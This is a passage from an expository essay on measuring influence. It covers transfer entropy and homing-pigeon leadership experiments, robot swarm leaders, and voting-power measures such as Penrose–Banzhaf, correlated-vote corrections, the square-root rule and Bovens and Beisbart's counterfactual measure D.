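Conditioning can also correct for the gust if someone recorded it. Once we know which way the gust pushed A, A's turn adds no information about B's next turn, and the transfer entropy falls to 0. The record has to include the gust that pushed A. By the time B turns, a new gust is at the front of the flock, and conditioning on that one would leave A's score unchanged because it has not reached B yet. If nobody measured the wind, adding more birds to the calculation may not help, because their headings are only imperfect signs of it.

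Even with a full record, conditioning can hide real influence, as it would in the version of the lamp example where A copies B. If A leads C and C leads B, A's score for influence on B is 0 once the calculation includes C, which is correct only if the aim is to find direct effects. If two leaders always turn together and B follows both, both score 0, because each leader's turns add no information once the observer knows the other's. James and colleagues explain that conditioning removes information that two sources share and adds information that they provide only in combination.

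Conditioning on many birds at once is also difficult in practice. Ten birds that can each turn only left or right have 1,024 possible combinations of turns at a single step, and real headings take many more than two values. Schreiber warned that conditioning on a large number of variables "poses immense numerical problems".

A later measure, intrinsic transfer entropy, excludes information that two series provide only in combination, according to *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017). This addresses the exclusive-or problem, but the gust example contains no such information, so A's score remains 0.32 bits.

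Some defenders accept a stronger restriction. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) treats transfer entropy as information transfer only when the source is one of the target's causal contributors. This rules out the gust example, because A does not contribute to B's turn. But the observer must then find out in some other way whether one bird affects another, and can use transfer entropy only to measure how much.

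### What each bird would have done alone

Pettit, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons*, found a way to do this for pairs of birds. They released 23 pigeons one at a time from the same place until each had learned its own way home. On average, a bird's later solo flights stayed within about 160 metres of its previous route, but about 650 metres from other birds' routes. They then released the birds in pairs and analysed 80 flights.

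A bird's solo route is a good estimate of where it would have gone without its partner, so comparing it with the pair's route gives a counterfactual measure. If the pair flies along one bird's usual route and away from the other's, the second bird has probably changed course because of the first. A gust could produce the same result only if it happened to blow both birds along one bird's usual route. The researchers also released each bird alone between paired flights to check that it still preferred its own route, and they ignored stretches where the two solo routes were converging.

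The pigeons turned to match their partner's direction and responded more strongly to a partner in front. In each pair, the bird that flew faster alone tended to fly slightly ahead and have more influence over the route. In the researchers' simulation, a difference in speed was enough to make one bird the leader, even though neither bird recognised the other or chose to defer to it.

Pettit and others extended this to flocks in *Speed determines leadership and leadership determines learning during pigeon flocking* (2015). A pigeon's speed on earlier solo flights predicted how much it led, but the straightness of its route on those flights did not. After a series of flights together, leaders had learned straighter routes than followers, perhaps because followers paid more attention to other birds than to the landscape. Nagy and colleagues had found weak signs that leaders were better navigators.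 The later study suggests that better navigation could be a result of leading instead of its cause.

The link between speed and rank would not by itself rule out gusts as the explanation, since a fast bird at the front would also meet them first. The evidence from solo routes is stronger because it shows that the bird in front can change where its partner goes, at least in pairs. Speed may also explain leadership in fish. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) reviews evidence that relative speed matters more than position in deciding which fish leads, so leadership can change from moment to moment. A ranking averaged over a whole recording would hide such changes.

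### Changing what a bird knows

Researchers have also tried to change a bird's rank by giving it more experience of the route. In *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016), three flocks of ten birds each flew home eight times. Three birds chosen at random from each flock then flew the route alone ten times each, before the flocks flew together six more times. The extra practice made these birds more efficient navigators, but on average their delays relative to untrained flockmates did not change, although they moved up the order in one flock and down in another. The untrained birds largely kept their order.

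The random choice of birds makes this good evidence about the effect of extra practice, but only for birds that already knew the route well. In an earlier experiment with pairs, the more experienced bird was more likely to lead. Sankey (2022) suggests that efficient navigation may matter in unfamiliar terrain and become less important as birds learn the way. Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, tested a larger difference in experience by putting birds that knew the release site in flocks with birds that had never flown from it. Experience did not determine most ranks, though the top place went to a more experienced bird.

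Isobel Watts and others then gave leaders wrong information, in *Misinformed leaders lose influence over pigeon flocks* (2016). Pigeons navigate partly by the sun, which requires a sense of the time of day. The researchers kept birds from eight flocks of five under artificial light shifted a few hours from the real day, so that they would misjudge the direction of home. Flocks strayed from their usual route when every bird had been kept under this light, but generally stayed on course when only the leader had. Audubon's *In homing pigeon flocks bad bosses quickly get demoted* reports that five of the eight leaders lost their place on the first flight and all eight did on the second.

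A bird's rank on ordinary flights is therefore a poor guide to what the flock will do if that bird is wrong. The experiment does not show why. The other birds may have stopped following the leader, or the leader may have noticed that they disagreed and started following them. The researchers changed what the leader knew but did not control where it flew, so in the second case the flock never had to choose whether to follow a leader that kept flying the wrong way.

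### Robots as leaders and as testers

In *Anonymous leadership and stochastic resonance in collectives of self-propelled robots* (2025), experimenters set one robot, the leader, to reverse its state every 30, 100 or 300 seconds, whatever the others did. A reliable correlation between the leader's state and the group's behaviour is therefore evidence of influence. The leader had almost no influence when the group was highly organised, and random behaviour largely masked its influence when there was a lot of noise. So the same behaviour by a leader can have very different effects in different groups.

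The researchers also compared groups with and without a leader. The leader made no significant difference to how orderly the group was overall, even though the group's changes were clearly correlated with the leader's. A leader that pushes a group first one way and then the other can affect it at every moment without changing its average, so even a comparison with a leaderless group can miss influence if it measures the wrong outcome.

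An outsider looking for the leader of a robot swarm cannot set the leader's behaviour but may be able to disturb it. Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025), in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, point out that most earlier methods rely only on watching the swarm, and that designers have developed ways to hide a swarm's leader from observers. They trained a robot to identify the leader by moving among the swarm's members and pushing them. They report high accuracy in simulations, including with swarm sizes not used in training, and successful tests with physical robots.

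In training, the robot earned rewards for making contact with the true leader. It guesses which member is the leader from how its contacts are distributed among the swarm, rather than from an estimate of how much the swarm moved after each push. The simulations compared it with other designs that could push, so they do not show how much pushing improves on watching alone.

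## Committees and electorates whose members vote alike

Committees are easier to study than pigeon flocks in one respect. Researchers have to discover how one pigeon's turn affects another's, whereas a committee's voting rule specifies which combinations of votes pass a bill. Anyone who knows the rule can work out whether the result would have changed if one member had voted the other way. This gives a counterfactual measure without an experiment, but it assumes the other members would still have voted as they did.

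### The probability of being decisive

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the standard measure of voting power in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter's vote decides the outcome when all voters vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no.

For any one of n voters, the other n − 1 can vote in 2^(n−1) equally likely ways. If her vote decides the result in η of those ways, her power is η / 2^(n−1). In a committee of five that decides by majority, her vote is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of their 16 possible combinations, so her power is 6/16 = 0.375. *Voting in the European Union* stresses that the measure concerns potential power, not the power that voters actually exert.

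When voters have different numbers of votes, their power need not be proportional to those numbers. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. A majority of the 29 votes is 15, and any two of the three largest jurisdictions together have at least that many. Each of these three is decisive when the other two disagree, so each has a power of 0.5. The jurisdiction with 2 votes is a dummy, meaning its vote can never change the outcome.

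### Why the measures agree for independent voters

Let ψ be the probability that a voter is decisive, and B the probability that the others pass the bill whatever she does. If her vote is independent of theirs, the bill passes with probability B + ψ when she votes yes and B when she votes no. The difference, ψ, is the correlational score that Dahl used for power. In the committee of five it is 11/16 − 5/16 = 6/16.

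The overall probability of passage is

A = B + ψp

so the derivative of A with respect to p is also ψ. In other words, ψ is the rate at which the bill's chances improve as the voter becomes more inclined to support it. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, regards this as a good reason to treat ψ as a measure of influence whenever the voter is independent, even if the other voters are not independent of each other.

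Success is also closely related to ψ. When a voter is decisive, she always gets the outcome she voted for. When she is not, the others have already settled the result, and an independent voter who is equally likely to vote either way will agree with it half the time. Therefore:

success = ψ + ½(1 − ψ)

decisiveness = 2 × success − 1

Each member of the committee of five succeeds with probability 11/16, and 2 × 11/16 − 1 is again 0.375.

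This relation requires the voter to vote independently and to vote yes exactly half the time. Suppose a committee passes 90% of bills, and a dummy votes yes on a random 90% of all bills. She gets the outcome she voted for 82% of the time, so the formula gives her a decisiveness of 0.64, although her true decisiveness is 0. Dahl's difference correctly gives 0, because bills pass equally often whichever way she votes.

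The relation led some researchers to treat success and decisiveness as the same thing. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley, for instance, wrote in 1979 that a well-known index of success was the Banzhaf index "in disguise". *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) disputes this, proving that the relation holds for every voter under every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. A different equation, from the political theorist Brian Barry, holds in general. In it, success equals decisiveness plus "luck", which is the probability of getting the outcome one voted for without being decisive.

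Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that assessing a voter's success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and a description of the voters' behaviour, given as a probability for each possible combination of votes. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fixes these probabilities in advance by making every combination equally likely.

### Five voters who never split three to two

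Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, credits G. Wilmers with an example of what can happen when votes are not independent. Five voters decide by majority, but they never divide three against two. The other 12 divisions are all equally likely:

| Yes votes | Number of divisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 1 | 5 | Fails |
| 4 | 5 | Passes |
| 5 | 1 | Passes |

The losing side never has more than one vote, so no voter is ever decisive, since switching a single vote cannot change the result. Each voter still has a high correlational score. She votes yes in six of the divisions, and the bill passes in five of those. It also passes in one of the six where she votes no, so her score is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. She gets the outcome she voted for in ten of the 12 divisions, all of which Barry would classify as luck.

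Machover calls it absurd to conclude that these voters have no influence over the outcome, but the probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether he is right. If the voters have all read the same report and would vote as they do whatever their colleagues did, no single voter makes a difference, and the score of 2/3 comes entirely from a common cause. But if several voters follow one colleague, a change in the leader's vote would change theirs too, so the leader has real influence. Holding the other votes fixed excludes this influence. *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2011) uses causal information to measure what an opinion leader's influence adds.

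In *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, Kaniovski defends assigning zero voting power to voters who always vote alike. His example is three voters who are always unanimous, half the time for the bill and half the time against. They may have power, he says, but they have no voting power, because voting power comes only from casting a vote. Someone who persuades colleagues before a vote is using another kind of power. This definition is consistent, but under it, measuring a voter's full influence on the outcome requires adding the effects of persuasion separately, and the definition gives no method for doing so.

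Beisbart's own proposal keeps decisiveness but applies it to groups. A group is critical if its members could change the result by voting differently while everyone else's vote stays the same. In *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes* (2007), he calculates that any given pair in Wilmers' example is critical half the time, although neither member is ever critical alone. Each voter gets a series of scores: the probability of being decisive alone, the probability that she and some partner could change the result together, and so on for larger groups. In Wilmers' example, the first three scores are 0, 2/3 and 1.

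Beisbart considers it an advantage that his measure needs no causal information, which is often hard to get. But without that information, the scores reflect only how many votes would have had to change, not whether the voter could have changed anyone's vote except her own. The scores may also fail to rank two voters, as in a case Beisbart constructs where one is more likely than the other to be decisive alone, but less likely to be able to change the result with a partner.

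### A dummy who shares a dictator's views

Machover also considers measuring power by success, but rejects this with the example of a dictator, whose vote alone settles every outcome, and a dummy who happens to have very similar preferences. If the dummy votes with the dictator on 95% of bills, she gets the outcome she voted for 95% of the time without affecting anything.

Sharing a powerful member's views can also move a dummy above members who do have some power. Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, uses a committee whose four members have 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes and need 6 to pass a bill. The member with 1 vote is a dummy. Suppose the others vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, while the dummy always votes with the largest member:

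| Member | Success | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 votes | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 2 votes (each of two) | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1 vote | 0.875 | 0 |

The dummy ties for first place in success and comes last in decisiveness. Last place is correct if she merely shares the largest member's views or copies that member's vote. But if the largest member always asks the dummy for advice and follows it, she has all the influence that comes with that member's 4 votes, even though every number in the table stays the same.

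How often a voter agrees with the outcome (success) can overstate their influence, while how often their vote would change the outcome with the other votes held fixed (decisiveness) can understate it. Freixas Bosch and Pons Vallès, in *Similarities and differences between success and decisiveness*, establish the exact conditions under which the two measures rank voters the same way. Even then, both rankings can be wrong about a voter who influences other people's votes.

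### The effect of correlation in small committees

Members of real committees rarely vote independently of each other. In *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, Kaniovski presents votes from the United States Supreme Court under Chief Justices Warren and Rehnquist, and concludes that the evidence overwhelmingly refutes independence. In his 2007 paper, he suggests reasons including shared information, similar preferences, strategic voting and tacit collusion.

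In that paper Kaniovski calculates how far the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is from the true probability of being decisive. One member votes independently, while the others each vote yes half the time and every pair of them has the same correlation c. Many patterns of voting fit a given correlation, so he chooses the one closest to independent voting. In a committee with an odd number of members n, the true probability is then lower than the Penrose–Banzhaf figure by this proportion:

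c(n − 1) / 2

For an even number of members, n − 2 replaces n − 1. With five members, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the probability of being decisive by 40%, from 0.375 to 0.225. With nine members, a correlation of only 0.1 also lowers it by 40%. Positive correlation makes close votes rarer, so an independent member has fewer chances to be decisive. Negative correlation has the opposite effect.

The formula has a limited range, because c(n − 1) cannot exceed 2 without producing negative probabilities. For nine members, the largest correlation it can handle is 0.25. It also depends on how Kaniovski fills in the details that a correlation leaves open. In Wilmers' example the correlation between any two votes is 1/3, and other patterns with the same correlation give quite different results for five voters:

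| Pattern of voting | Correlation | Probability of being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.375 |
| All voters share one probability of voting yes, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Kaniovski's pattern | 1/3 | 0.125 |
| Wilmers' example | 1/3 | 0 |

All three correlated patterns give a lower figure than independent voting. How much lower depends on both the correlation and how often the whole group divides closely.

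Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, simulated all possible voting games with up to six players. When votes were positively correlated, both the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index tended to overestimate power, but the Shapley–Shubik index was closer to the true probability of being decisive in most cases. The same was true for the Council of Ministers of the European Union.

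These errors do not necessarily change the ranking of members by power. Kaniovski also tried the committee with 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, letting the smaller members' votes correlate more strongly with each other than with the largest member's. The largest member's power fell from 0.75 to 0.70 and each middle member's from 0.25 to 0.225, while the power of the one-vote member, a dummy, stayed at 0.

### One vote in a large electorate

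The assumption of independence makes a much larger difference in national elections. If n voters vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either side, one voter is decisive when the others split evenly. For large n, a standard approximation gives:

P(decisive) ≈ √(2/π) / √n ≈ 0.8 / √n

The probability is about 1 in 125 with 10,000 voters and 1 in 1,250 with a million. Making the electorate 100 times as large therefore reduces a voter's power only tenfold.

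This result depends on large elections being extremely close. With a million independent voters, each party's share of the vote would have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so in about 95% of elections each share would be within 0.1 points of 50%. Gelman and colleagues point out that real elections do not follow this pattern, because local, regional and national swings affect many voters at once. A recession or a scandal can move millions of votes the same way, and adding more voters does not average out its effect.

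If such swings make results vary equally widely in electorates of every size, a voter's probability of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/n. Suppose each party's share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points whatever the number of voters. A voter is then decisive about once in 750 elections with 10,000 voters, and once in 75,000 with a million. Each vote has the same formal effect as before, but far fewer elections are close enough for one vote to change the result.

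Gelman and colleagues tested the two predictions against elections of different sizes. They measured the winning margin as a share of the vote and fitted a curve proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters. The exponent α would be −0.5 if people voted independently and 0 if margins did not depend on the number of voters. For presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 in the 50 American states, the best fit was −0.16.

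They then repeated the analysis for the following elections:

- both houses of American state legislatures, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- European national elections, 1950–98

They left out contests in which the loser received less than 10% of the vote. In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They summarise the margins as flat or falling roughly as n^−0.1, so the probability of being decisive falls roughly as n^−0.9. By that estimate, a voter in an electorate 100 times as large is about 63 times less likely to be decisive, compared with 10 times less likely under independent voting.

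A simulation supports their explanation. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts and removed the national swings by shifting every year's results so that the national average was a tie. They then built artificial states from randomly chosen districts, which removed the state and regional swings as well. The best-fitting α was now −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if people vote independently. The districts still differed from one another as much as before, so the shared swings must account for most of the gap between the real elections and the square-root result.

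The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns average margins, while a voter's power depends on the probability of an almost exact tie. The conclusion follows only if the distribution of election results has much the same shape in small and large electorates. An earlier study by Gelman and two others addressed this with a forecasting model that estimated the probability of a decisive vote for president in each state. That probability varied little with state size, and was slightly higher in the smallest states because every state gets at least three electoral votes. This finding also conflicts with the independent-voting result, which predicts a clear advantage for voters in large states.

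### How many votes a country should have

Penrose's result is the basis for the square-root rule, a well-known proposal for international councils in which each country's delegate votes as the majority of that country's citizens would. A citizen influences the council's decision only if her vote is decisive within her country and her country's vote is decisive in the council, so her power is the product of the probabilities of these two events. If citizens vote independently, the probability that her vote is decisive in a country of N voters is proportional to 1/√N. Citizens of different countries therefore have equal power if each country's probability of being decisive in the council is proportional to √N.

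*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains that Penrose suggested approximating this by giving countries voting weights proportional to √N. A country of 400 million people would then have ten times as many votes as one of 4 million. If the first probability is proportional to 1/N, as the election data roughly suggest, the weights should be proportional to population. The larger country should then have 100 times as many votes, and the square-root rule would underrepresent its citizens.

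*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) acknowledges that strong correlations change its result, and says that a citizen's power is proportional to 1/N if everyone in a country votes the same way. This is better read as an equal share of the citizens' combined power. It can't be the probability of being decisive, because no single vote can change the outcome in a country of more than two people who always vote alike.

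Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, avoid this difficulty by defining fairness differently. They look for the weights that make the council's vote match the total popular vote as closely as possible, on average. If voters in different countries are independent of each other, each country's weight should be proportional to its expected margin, the number of votes by which the winning side is ahead. This is because a delegate who votes with the majority also votes against the minority, and so represents only the difference between them.

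How the expected margin grows with N depends on why people in the same country agree. In one of Kirsch and Langner's models a shared bias, such as a tradition or the influence of opinion makers, affects everyone in the country. In another, taken from the physics of magnets, voters influence each other because each prefers to agree with the rest:

| Why voters in a country agree | Fair weight grows in proportion to |
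|---|---|
| They vote independently, so agreement is accidental | √N |
| A shared bias affects them all | N |
| They influence each other weakly | √N |
| They influence each other at a critical strength | N^(3/4) |
| They influence each other strongly | N |

In large countries, even a slight shared bias makes the fair weights proportional to population. Weak mutual influence makes margins larger, but by the same factor in every country, so the square-root rule still holds. Knowing that voters tend to agree is therefore not enough to choose the weights. When mutual influence is strong, large countries almost never divide evenly, so the probability of being decisive is practically zero, as in Wilmers' example. The expected margin still gives usable weights in that case because it does not depend on anyone being decisive.

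Kirsch and Langner also consider a bias shared by voters in every country. Delegates from large countries then nearly always vote the same way, so almost any set of weights does about equally well. Whether the square-root rule is fair matters most when countries disagree.

Kaniovski offers his own correction, which gives more weight to countries whose citizens vote more alike. Giving them more weight is reasonable, but his formula cannot be applied to real countries with noticeable correlations. For a million voters, it requires the correlation between any two of them to be below about 0.000002.

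### Judging a constitution without knowing the voters

Defenders of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure reply that it was never meant to describe actual voters. Dan Felsenthal and Machover, in *The voting power approach* (2003), defend it as a measure of the part of a voter's power that comes from the decision rule alone. People who write a constitution do not know which issues will arise or who will be allied with whom in fifty years, and they may think it unfair to take current alliances into account. Their *A Priori Voting Power* (2004) rejects the charge that this kind of power is worthless or inapplicable because it differs from actual power.

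This defence is convincing for some questions. In the committee whose members have 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, the member with 1 vote is a dummy however the members behave, and anyone designing the committee would want to know that. Despite the errors he found, Kaniovski accepts the measure as valid for assessing rules at the constitutional stage. He objects only to using it to forecast how often a voter will be decisive.

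The defence is weaker for the square-root rule. Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution should ignore temporary political patterns. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes for being far from the political centre. But they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still allow neighbours to vote alike, and in such models power can fall as 1/√n, as 1/n or at any rate in between. The voting rule does not determine which rate is right, so even someone who knows nothing about the voters has to make an assumption about how correlated their votes are.

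The economist Dennis Leech justifies counting every combination equally in a different way. He argues that each voter has the right to choose how to vote, so voters are entitled to produce any combination. This explains why no combination should be left out, but not why all should be equally probable. Gelman and colleagues would base the probabilities on patterns that recur across many elections. On their figures, a country's fair weight would be its population raised to the power of 0.9, but they hesitate to recommend this because weights proportional to population are close to it and easier to explain.

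## Three judges whose votes fit two causal stories

A voter whose colleague follows her can change two votes by changing her own. Decisiveness does not count the second vote because it holds everyone else's fixed. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Claus Beisbart designed a measure, D, that counts both. Their *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (2008) uses a small imaginary court to show that two judges with equally successful voting records can differ in influence. Computing D requires knowing why the judges agree, not only how often.

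### The measure D

D compares what happened with what would have happened if one voter had cast the opposite vote. On occasions when she voted no, the gain from switching her vote is:

D₀ = Q(bill passes if she votes yes | she voted no) − P(bill passes | she voted no)

P is an ordinary conditional probability, which an observer can estimate from past votes. Q is the probability of a counterfactual, and no record contains it, because nobody votes both ways on the same bill. On occasions when she voted yes, the corresponding difference is:

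D₁ = P(bill passes | she voted yes) − Q(bill passes if she votes no | she voted yes)

D is the average of the two, weighted by how often she votes each way:

D = D₀ × P(she votes no) + D₁ × P(she votes yes)

Bovens and Beisbart compare this with how researchers assess a medical treatment. Researchers ask how survival would have changed if the patients who took the treatment had refused it, and if those who refused it had taken it. They then average the two answers, weighted by group size. The result is the average treatment effect, also called the average causal effect. D is the same quantity, with a yes vote in place of the treatment and the passing of the bill in place of survival.

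### Working out a vote that nobody cast

To calculate Q, Bovens and Beisbart use a procedure that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994. For a voter who actually voted no, it has three steps:

1. From her no vote, infer the probable state of everything that her vote does not affect, such as earlier votes and any causes she shares with her colleagues.
2. Switch her vote to yes and leave all those things as they were.
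3. Recompute everything that her vote does affect, including the votes of any followers and the result.

The second step rules out what philosophers call backtracking, which here means revising the causes of a vote as well as its effects when we imagine the vote changed. Suppose Thomas usually copies Scalia. If we learn that Thomas voted yes, we should conclude that Scalia probably did too. But if Thomas had voted yes after Scalia voted no, Scalia's vote would still have been no. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Bovens and Beisbart treat the switch as a small miracle that changes the vote and nothing before it. If backtracking were allowed, Q would be a conditional probability from the record, and D would become the correlational score.

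### The same record under two stories

The court has three judges, whom Bovens and Beisbart call Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg only to make them easier to remember. It decides by majority, and each judge votes yes half the time. Scalia and Thomas agree on 90% of proposals, while Ginsburg votes independently of both.

The correlational scores follow from these facts alone. When Scalia votes yes, Thomas does too with probability 0.9, and the proposal passes. Otherwise it passes only if Ginsburg votes yes, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of passing is therefore 0.95 when Scalia votes yes and, by the same reasoning, 0.05 when he votes no, so his score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Thomas's score is also 0.9, because swapping the two men leaves the probabilities unchanged. When Ginsburg votes yes, the proposal fails only if both men vote no, which has probability 0.45. When she votes no, it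 passes only if both vote yes, which also has probability 0.45. Her score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

In one story, the two men agree because Thomas watches Scalia and copies him nine times in ten. Suppose Scalia voted no. The probability that the proposal passed anyway is 0.05. If Scalia switches to yes, Thomas reacts to the new vote and votes yes with probability 0.9. The proposal now fails only if Thomas and Ginsburg both vote no, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it passes with probability 0.95. Scalia's gain from switching is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The setup is symmetric between yes and no, so D₁ equals D₀, and D is 0.9.

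Now suppose Thomas voted no. Scalia also voted no with probability 0.9, and the proposal passed with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Thomas switches to yes, Scalia does not react, so his probability of voting no is still 0.9. The proposal then fails only if Scalia and Ginsburg both voted no, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it passes with probability 0.55. Thomas's D is therefore 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. Ginsburg's vote neither affects the others nor shares a cause with them, so her D equals her correlational score of 0.1.

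In the other story, neither man follows the other, and they agree because they have similar political views. Bovens and Beisbart represent this with a variable for the type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both men vote no | 0.45 |
| Only Thomas votes yes | 0.05 |
| Only Scalia votes yes | 0.05 |
| Both men vote yes | 0.45 |

If Scalia voted no, the proposal was of the first type with probability 0.9 and of the second with probability 0.1. Switching his vote does not change the type, so Thomas's vote stays the same. The calculation is then the same as the one just done for Thomas and gives 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. Ginsburg's D is again 0.1.

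| Judge | Correlational score, either story | D if Scalia leads Thomas | D if they share views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thomas | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ginsburg | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlational score puts the two men level. That is the right order if they share views and the wrong one if Scalia leads.

In the last column, D equals the probability that the judge's vote is decisive. This is true for any voter who does not affect the other votes, however closely her vote matches them. Scalia's vote decides the result when Thomas and Ginsburg disagree, which is half the time, and Ginsburg's decides it when Scalia and Thomas disagree, which is one time in ten. If all the votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, D is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which is 0.5 for each judge here.

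D also depends on the voting rule. Suppose Scalia has three votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs three. Scalia is then a dictator, and the D-values are 1, 0 and 0 in both stories, although Thomas still has a correlational score of 0.8. In the committee whose members have 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes and need 6, the dummy and the largest member always vote alike, and the dummy's D depends on why. It is 0 if she copies the largest member or merely shares that member's views, and 0.75, the same as the largest member's, if the largest member always follows her advice.

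### A score for forecasters

*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) defends the correlational score as a measure in its own right. For a yes-or-no vote, the prediction value is the same difference in probabilities that Dahl used for senators. Koster, Kurz and colleagues say it measures how informative a member's decision is, and that it measures influence only when that decision is independent of the others.

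They computed the prediction value for parties in the Dutch Parliament from votes between 2008 and 2010. The left-wing SP had 25 seats and the right-wing Verdonk party had one, but the two voted the same way every time, so their prediction values were equal. The GL party had the second-highest value, although it was in opposition and ranked only sixth in seats.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their measure does not separate correlation from causation. If a member with no votes always takes the same side as everyone else, her prediction value is 1 whether the others obey her as a guru, she and the rest all follow someone else, or they all reach agreement through debate. They call this "more a feature than a flaw", since knowing her decision would reveal the outcome in all three cases. That is fair for forecasting votes, but a lobbyist deciding which member to persuade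 needs to tell these cases apart.

They also suggest an extension that would move their measure closer to D. It would start with each member's initial inclination, model how discussion turns inclinations into votes, and measure how well one member's inclination predicts the result. If the inclinations are independent, one member's inclination can be associated with the result only by affecting it, so the correlational and counterfactual scores agree. But Scalia and Thomas may have similar inclinations before any discussion, so a common cause could again associate one judge's inclination with the result even if that inclination didn't affect it.

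### Five voters in a chain

The imaginary court is simple enough that the D-values are fairly obvious. Wilmers' example is harder. Five voters decide by majority but never split three to two, so no voter is ever decisive, yet each has a correlational score of 2/3.

Bovens and Beisbart suppose that the five vote in order, each taking account of all the earlier votes. They choose the probabilities so that the 12 permitted divisions remain equally likely. No earlier vote affects the first voter, so her D equals her correlational score, 5/6 − 1/6 = 4/6.

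When the second voter votes no, the first voter has also voted no with probability 2/3, and the bill passes with probability 1/6. We find her D by switching her vote to yes. If the first voter voted no, the remaining three are equally likely to all vote no or all join her, so the bill passes with probability 1/2. If the first voter voted yes, there are already two yes votes. The five never cast exactly two or three yes votes, so at least two more will follow and the bill is certain to pass. The probability of passing is now 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, so her D is 2/3 − 1/6 = 3/6.

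| Voter | D |
|---|---|
| First | 4/6 |
| Second | 3/6 |
| Third | 2/6 |
| Fourth | 3/12 |
| Fifth | 0 |

The scores fall along the chain because each voter has fewer people left to influence. The fifth voter has nobody left to influence, so her D is just her probability of being decisive.

The fourth voter's score is less certain because switching her vote can produce combinations of votes that never occur, such as the first and fourth voting yes and the second and third voting no. The fifth voter would then decide the result, but the probabilities do not determine how she would vote. Bovens and Beisbart handle this by giving every missing combination the same small probability and letting it shrink to zero, which makes the fifth voter equally likely to vote yes or no and gives a score of 3/12. They note that other ways of approaching zero give other scores, ranging from 0 to 1/3.

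The upper limit on the fourth voter's score should be 1/2. In half the cases where she votes no, exactly one of the first three has voted yes. If the fifth voter would always side with her in those cases, switching her vote to yes gives the bill three votes and it passes. The reverse holds when she switches from yes to no. She could therefore outrank the third voter, whose score is fixed at 2/6, but we cannot tell from the voting record whether she does.

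The ranking depends on the assumed order. Any other order of the five fits the same 12 divisions, so any of them could rank first. Bovens and Beisbart begin their paper by objecting that decisiveness gives everyone 0 in an example like this. Their own measure avoids that result only if some voters influence others. If a common cause explains all the agreement, every D is also 0.

### When a yes vote defeats the bill

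D can also be negative. Suppose Scalia influences both colleagues, and each of them agrees with him with probability a, independently of the other. When he votes yes, the proposal fails only if both vote no, which has probability (1 − a)². When he votes no, it passes only if both vote yes, which has the same probability. His D is therefore:

D = 1 − 2(1 − a)²

Each of the others is decisive when the remaining two disagree, so each has a D of 1 − a. If both colleagues follow Scalia nine times in ten, the D-values are 0.98, 0.1 and 0.1. If they dislike him so much that they always vote against him, his D is −1 and each of theirs is 1. His yes vote guarantees defeat and his no vote guarantees success. (Bovens and Beisbart state that D always lies between 0 and 1, but this example of theirs shows that the range is −1 to 1.)

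D measures what a voter could do, even if she never does it. Thomas and Ginsburg therefore have the highest possible score, although Scalia's vote completely determines theirs. They always outvote him two to one, so either could reverse the result by switching sides.

Bovens and Beisbart say that D measures how far switching a vote changes the outcome, regardless of what the voter wants. This is their answer to another possible objection, that a judge with a D of −1 is in an excellent position because he can get what he wants by voting against it.

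Negative values are a bigger problem when mixed with positive ones. Bovens and Beisbart imagine that the others tend to copy Scalia on economic issues and oppose him on social morality. If they always do so, and half the proposals are of each kind, his average D is 0, even though switching his vote would change every result. Bovens and Beisbart recommend a separate causal model for each kind of issue, which works if the observer knows which kinds to separate.

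Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, propose another measure, the probability that the outcome would have been different if the voter had voted differently. It counts changes in both directions, so it can't be negative, and opposite changes don't cancel. Scalia would score 1 in the mixed case. For a voter who influences nobody else, the new measure is again the probability of being decisive.

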